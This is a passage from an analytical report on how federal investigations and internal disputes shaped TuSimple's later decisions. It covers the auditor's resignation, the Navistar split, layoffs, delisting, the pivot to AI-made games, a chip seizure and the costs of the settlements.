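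Hawley based his letter on press reports, so it is not independent evidence, and he went beyond what Bellan's summary supports. He wrote that TuSimple had shared source code with "Chinese state-linked entities" in "blatant disregard" of the agreement, whereas the summary describes employees downloading the code and reports that CFIUS found no technical violation. But Hawley also focused on export controls, and the settlement did not resolve whether any of the material needed an export license. Export law applies separately from the National Security Agreement, so a transfer that was permitted before the agreement's compliance deadline could still have required a license. The answer depends on the material's technical details, which are not public.

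Hawley evidently knew of no criminal prosecution when he wrote his letter. He asked the Justice Department to "open" an investigation, two and a half years after the Journal had reported that the FBI was conducting one, and he complained that TuSimple had not faced serious consequences.

Ten months later, the discussion of regulatory investigations in CreateAI's accounts covered CFIUS, the SEC and a dispute with customs officials over a shipment of Nvidia chips. The accounts did not mention the FBI or a Justice Department investigation, but this is weak evidence that there was none. The Justice Department does not usually confirm or deny investigations, and prosecutors need not tell a company that they are investigating it or have stopped. The accounts also cover the company's own legal risks, so they might not include an inquiry into a former executive. Most federal crimes have a five-year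 limit for bringing charges, so prosecutors could still act until the summer of 2027 on conduct from the summer of 2022.

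## Which of TuSimple's later decisions did the investigations shape?

Between November 2022 and the end of 2024, TuSimple lost its auditor and its main American partner, cut its staff, closed its US trucking business, left the Nasdaq and moved into video games and animation. The company was also losing a lot of money, its founders had fallen out, and other self-driving companies were struggling. The best-documented effects came from TuSimple's own Hydron investigation and the boardroom fight that followed, but it is harder to show that the federal inquiries drove any particular decision.

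### The auditor's resignation and the late reports

KPMG, which had audited TuSimple's accounts for 2020 and 2021, resigned on 17 November 2022, a week after the founders removed the independent directors. In a letter attached to TuSimple's *Form 8-K/A* (2022), KPMG told the SEC that it had resigned because of "recent events that culminated in the dismissal" of the board, including its audit committee.

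A listed company's auditor reports to the audit committee, which is supposed to be independent of the managers whose figures the auditor checks. The removals left TuSimple without such a committee and led to the return of Chen, whose other company the committee had not finished investigating. KPMG did not mention the federal inquiries, although the "recent events" it cited could include them.

In its *Notice of Delisting or Failure to Satisfy a Continued Listing Rule*, TuSimple reported no disagreements with KPMG about accounting, and KPMG agreed with that statement. The one weakness KPMG had flagged concerned manual journal entries at the end of 2020, long before the Hydron investigation.

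In November 2022, TuSimple blamed its late financial reporting on the changes of directors and chief executive, but in mid-2023 it blamed the resignation of its auditor, KPMG. The first explanation fits the third-quarter report for 2022 better, because TuSimple told the SEC that this report would be late on 15 November, two days before KPMG resigned. The resignation better explains the later delays, since a listed company can't file a complete annual report without an audit.

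Nasdaq sent its first warning on the day KPMG resigned. On 5 May 2023, with the third-quarter and annual reports for 2022 overdue, Nasdaq's staff refused to give TuSimple more time and decided to delist it. TuSimple appealed, and after a hearing in June, a Nasdaq panel let it stay listed if it filed the overdue reports, and one more that was almost due, by 30 September.

Nasdaq cited late filings, so the Hydron investigation affected TuSimple's listing indirectly, through the removal of the board and the loss of the auditor.

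### The end of the Navistar partnership

On 5 December 2022, TuSimple and Navistar announced that they were ending their agreement to develop a self-driving truck (TuSimple, 2022). Navistar, which makes International trucks, had worked with TuSimple since 2018. Their 2020 agreement called for production by 2024 and gave Navistar a minority stake in TuSimple, according to FleetOwner's *Navistar and TuSimple end self-driving truck development pact* (2022). The companies did not publicly explain why they ended the agreement, and they said they might work together again.

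The best evidence of a link to the investigations is a warning to investors in TuSimple's mid-2023 report. Without naming Navistar, TuSimple wrote that business partners had raised concerns about its press coverage and the allegations in it, which had "undermined their confidence to continue doing business with us". It listed government investigations among the subjects of that coverage, along with board turnover, lawsuits and truck safety.

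A link is therefore plausible but not documented. The break came less than four weeks after the founders removed the directors, and a manufacturer would have had good reason to be wary of a partner that had no independent board and faced a federal inquiry into how it shared information. But Traton, Volkswagen's truck group, had taken over Navistar in 2021 and may have had other plans for self-driving trucks.

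Safety may also have worried Navistar. One of TuSimple's trucks had crashed in April 2022, causing no injuries and only minor damage to the truck. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration investigated and closed the case without penalties, but TuSimple acknowledged that the crash had brought bad publicity.

The break left TuSimple without an American manufacturer. It had 7,485 reservations for purpose-built self-driving trucks at the end of September 2022, and now had to find another company to make them.

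### The job cuts

Ten days after the Navistar announcement, the board approved cutting about 350 jobs, or 25% of the workforce. In May 2023 it approved cutting about 300 more, or 30% of those who remained. TuSimple said it was aligning its costs with its strategic priorities. The cuts left about 750 employees, 250 of them in the US business.

TuSimple's losses alone could explain the job cuts. In the first nine months of 2022, its operations used $256 million in cash, while its revenue was $7.5 million. It still had more than $1 billion, enough for about three years at that rate. But it expected to need more capital before its trucks could pay for themselves, and it warned that bad publicity, management turnover and partners' doubts could worsen the terms. The federal investigations added to the bad publicity and probably made saving money more urgent, but there is no evidence that the board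 cut jobs because of them.

Other self-driving companies that faced no comparable investigations were also cutting back or closing. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in October 2022. Embark Trucks laid off most of its staff in March 2023, and Waymo suspended its truck program that July. Aurora, however, survived the weak market and began hauling freight without drivers in Texas in 2025.

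### The reversal of strategy

In 2022 TuSimple explored selling its Asian business to ease security concerns. This was the strategic decision most clearly linked to government scrutiny. CFIUS had worried about the China team's access to technology developed in the US, and a sale would have separated that team from the American company.

On 28 June 2023, TuSimple announced that it was reviewing its options for the US business and had hired the investment bank Perella Weinberg Partners. It said its goal was to maximize shareholder value. On 4 December 2023, it said it would wind down its US self-driving operations, sell US assets and shift to the Asia-Pacific region.

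Security concerns alone do not explain this reversal. Closing the American business would not have reassured officials worried about technology leaving the country, because the company could still have tried to take that technology abroad.

The company's finances explain more of the decision to give up the US business. In 2023 it lost $199 million before tax in the US and $81 million elsewhere, according to CreateAI's accounts, although only a third of its employees worked in the US business by the middle of that year. Some of the US loss presumably came from head-office and legal expenses rather than trucking. But TuSimple had lost Navistar as a partner and still had industry partners in Asia, so the US business was the obvious one to give up.

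The investigations probably made that business harder to run and sell. TuSimple told investors that complying with the National Security Agreement was costly and could limit its activities. It also warned that its reputation and its partners' confidence affected its strategic options. These statements make a link to the closure plausible, but TuSimple never said the inquiries were the reason.

The founders' quarrel may have contributed too. Hou resigned from the board in March 2023, less than four months before the review of the US business began. His departure left Chen as the only founder on the board. CreateAI later sued Hou's new company, Bot Auto, for misappropriating trade secrets and infringing patents. A Texas court scheduled the trade-secret trial for October 2026.

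### Leaving Nasdaq

In January 2024 TuSimple decided to leave Nasdaq and end its registration with the SEC. It said the benefits of being a public company no longer justified the costs, and that higher interest rates had changed how investors valued technology companies without commercial products.

This explanation is credible because the company was closing its main business and had little revenue. The investigations may have made staying public more expensive, but the company did not cite them. The earlier delisting fight is not evidence that Nasdaq forced the company out, since the panel had let it stay listed on conditions.

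The move made the company harder to track. CreateAI's shares now trade over the counter, and its *Annual Report* (2026) follows that market's less demanding disclosure guidelines. The SEC can still pursue the company over statements it made while it was listed on Nasdaq.

### The move into games and animation

On 14 August 2024 TuSimple announced that it would use generative AI to make video games and animation. It presented this as a way to apply its existing technology to a new business. It said it would still pursue autonomous driving through partnerships and licensing.

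By March 2026 CreateAI had about 210 employees across the US, China and Japan. Its executive office was still in San Diego, but it listed Beijing as its principal place of business. Its projects included games based on the work of the martial-arts novelist Jin Yong and on *The Three-Body Problem*, Liu Cixin's science fiction series.

There is no good evidence that the investigations caused TuSimple's move into entertainment. The company announced the move three months after settling with CFIUS, but the timing does not explain why it chose that field. Closing its US trucking business had left it with cash and a need for new business, which it could have sought in many other fields.

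Some shareholders suspected self-dealing. In July 2024 an anonymous letter suggested that managers or directors might be benefiting from the new business and improperly moving assets to China. Outside lawyers and the audit committee investigated and found no basis for the concerns.

In February 2025, the investment fund Camac made similar accusations in a derivative suit against Chen, Cheng Lu, Sina and others. It alleged that they had wasted company assets on games and animation and arranged deals with related parties. The case was still at an early stage in March 2026.

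The founders' dispute bears more directly on this decision than the federal investigations do. In November 2024, Hou went to court in Delaware to regain control of shares carrying about 30% of the votes, which Chen was voting under their 2022 agreement. The judge ruled in October 2025 that the agreement was still in force, so Chen could keep using Hou's votes to support directors who favored the new strategy.

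### Obstacles to moving assets abroad

As TuSimple shifted toward Asia, courts and customs officials had to decide what it could take out of the United States. The Wilhoites filed their trade-secret suit 18 days after TuSimple announced the US closure. In January 2024, as the US business was winding down, Judge Benitez temporarily banned sending the company's trade secrets abroad.

That order came from a private suit rather than a federal investigation. It restricted technology but not the movement of cash. Camac later asked the Delaware court to stop the company from transferring more than $1 million a month abroad, but the court refused in April 2025.

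In November 2023, the month before it announced the US closure, TuSimple shipped Nvidia A100 chips to its subsidiary in Australia, and US Customs and Border Protection seized the shipment. The A100 is a powerful processor for training AI models, and the US had restricted its sale to China since 2022.

CreateAI says in its defense that it took legal advice before the shipment. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reviewed the chips' technical specifications and confirmed that they could go to Australia without an export license. The company had told the firm that the chips were for its own use there.

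The advice supports the company's claim that it tried to follow the rules, but the advice depended on what the company had said about the chips' destination and use. If customs officials suspected that the chips would go on to China, permission to send them to Australia would not resolve that concern. This is only one possible explanation, because CreateAI does not give the agency's reason for the seizure. No evidence shows that the CFIUS, SEC or FBI inquiries led to the seizure.

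The company petitioned for the chips' return in March 2024 and answered the agency's questions that July. Customs denied the petition in February 2025. CreateAI appealed in April 2025 and reported no material progress almost a year later.

### What the settlements cost

Shareholder lawsuits cost TuSimple far more than the government did. In August 2024, the company agreed to settle a class action for $189 million without admitting wrongdoing. Insurance covered $15 million and the company paid the other $174 million, 29 times the $6 million CFIUS fine and more than the $132.8 million that CreateAI distributed to shareholders in December 2025.

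Only part of that money can be connected to the matters under investigation. A shareholder filed the first of the two original suits on 31 August 2022, two months before TuSimple disclosed the Hydron dealings, and accused the company of misleading investors about its self-driving technology. The second, filed on 10 November, concerned the undisclosed Hydron work and the information TuSimple had shared.

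The court combined the suits in July 2023, and the amended complaint covered both Hydron and safety. CreateAI does not divide the $174 million settlement between the two, so the full amount cannot be attributed to the Hydron affair. The Hydron claims also did not depend on any federal agency's findings. The second suit came ten days after TuSimple's own disclosure, when none of the agencies had announced a result.

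In June 2024, a month after the CFIUS settlement, the board's compensation committee approved a $15 million retention bonus for Cheng Lu, two and a half times the fine. The reasons included his continued service, his work on the settlement and the lawsuits, and his agreement to give up some severance terms. The company does not say how much of the bonus was for each.

In December 2024 all the parties to the derivative suits except Hou agreed to settle for $42.5 million, again without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered claims over the Hydron dealings, the removal of the directors and the alleged transfer of trade secrets. CreateAI expects to receive about $30 million of it.

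Hou opposed the settlement, but the federal court in San Diego approved it on 23 July 2025. He appealed to the Ninth Circuit the next month and filed his opening brief on 3 March 2026. CreateAI does not explain his grounds in its accounts. CreateAI's brief was due on 1 May 2026, and the company said it could not predict when the appeal would end.
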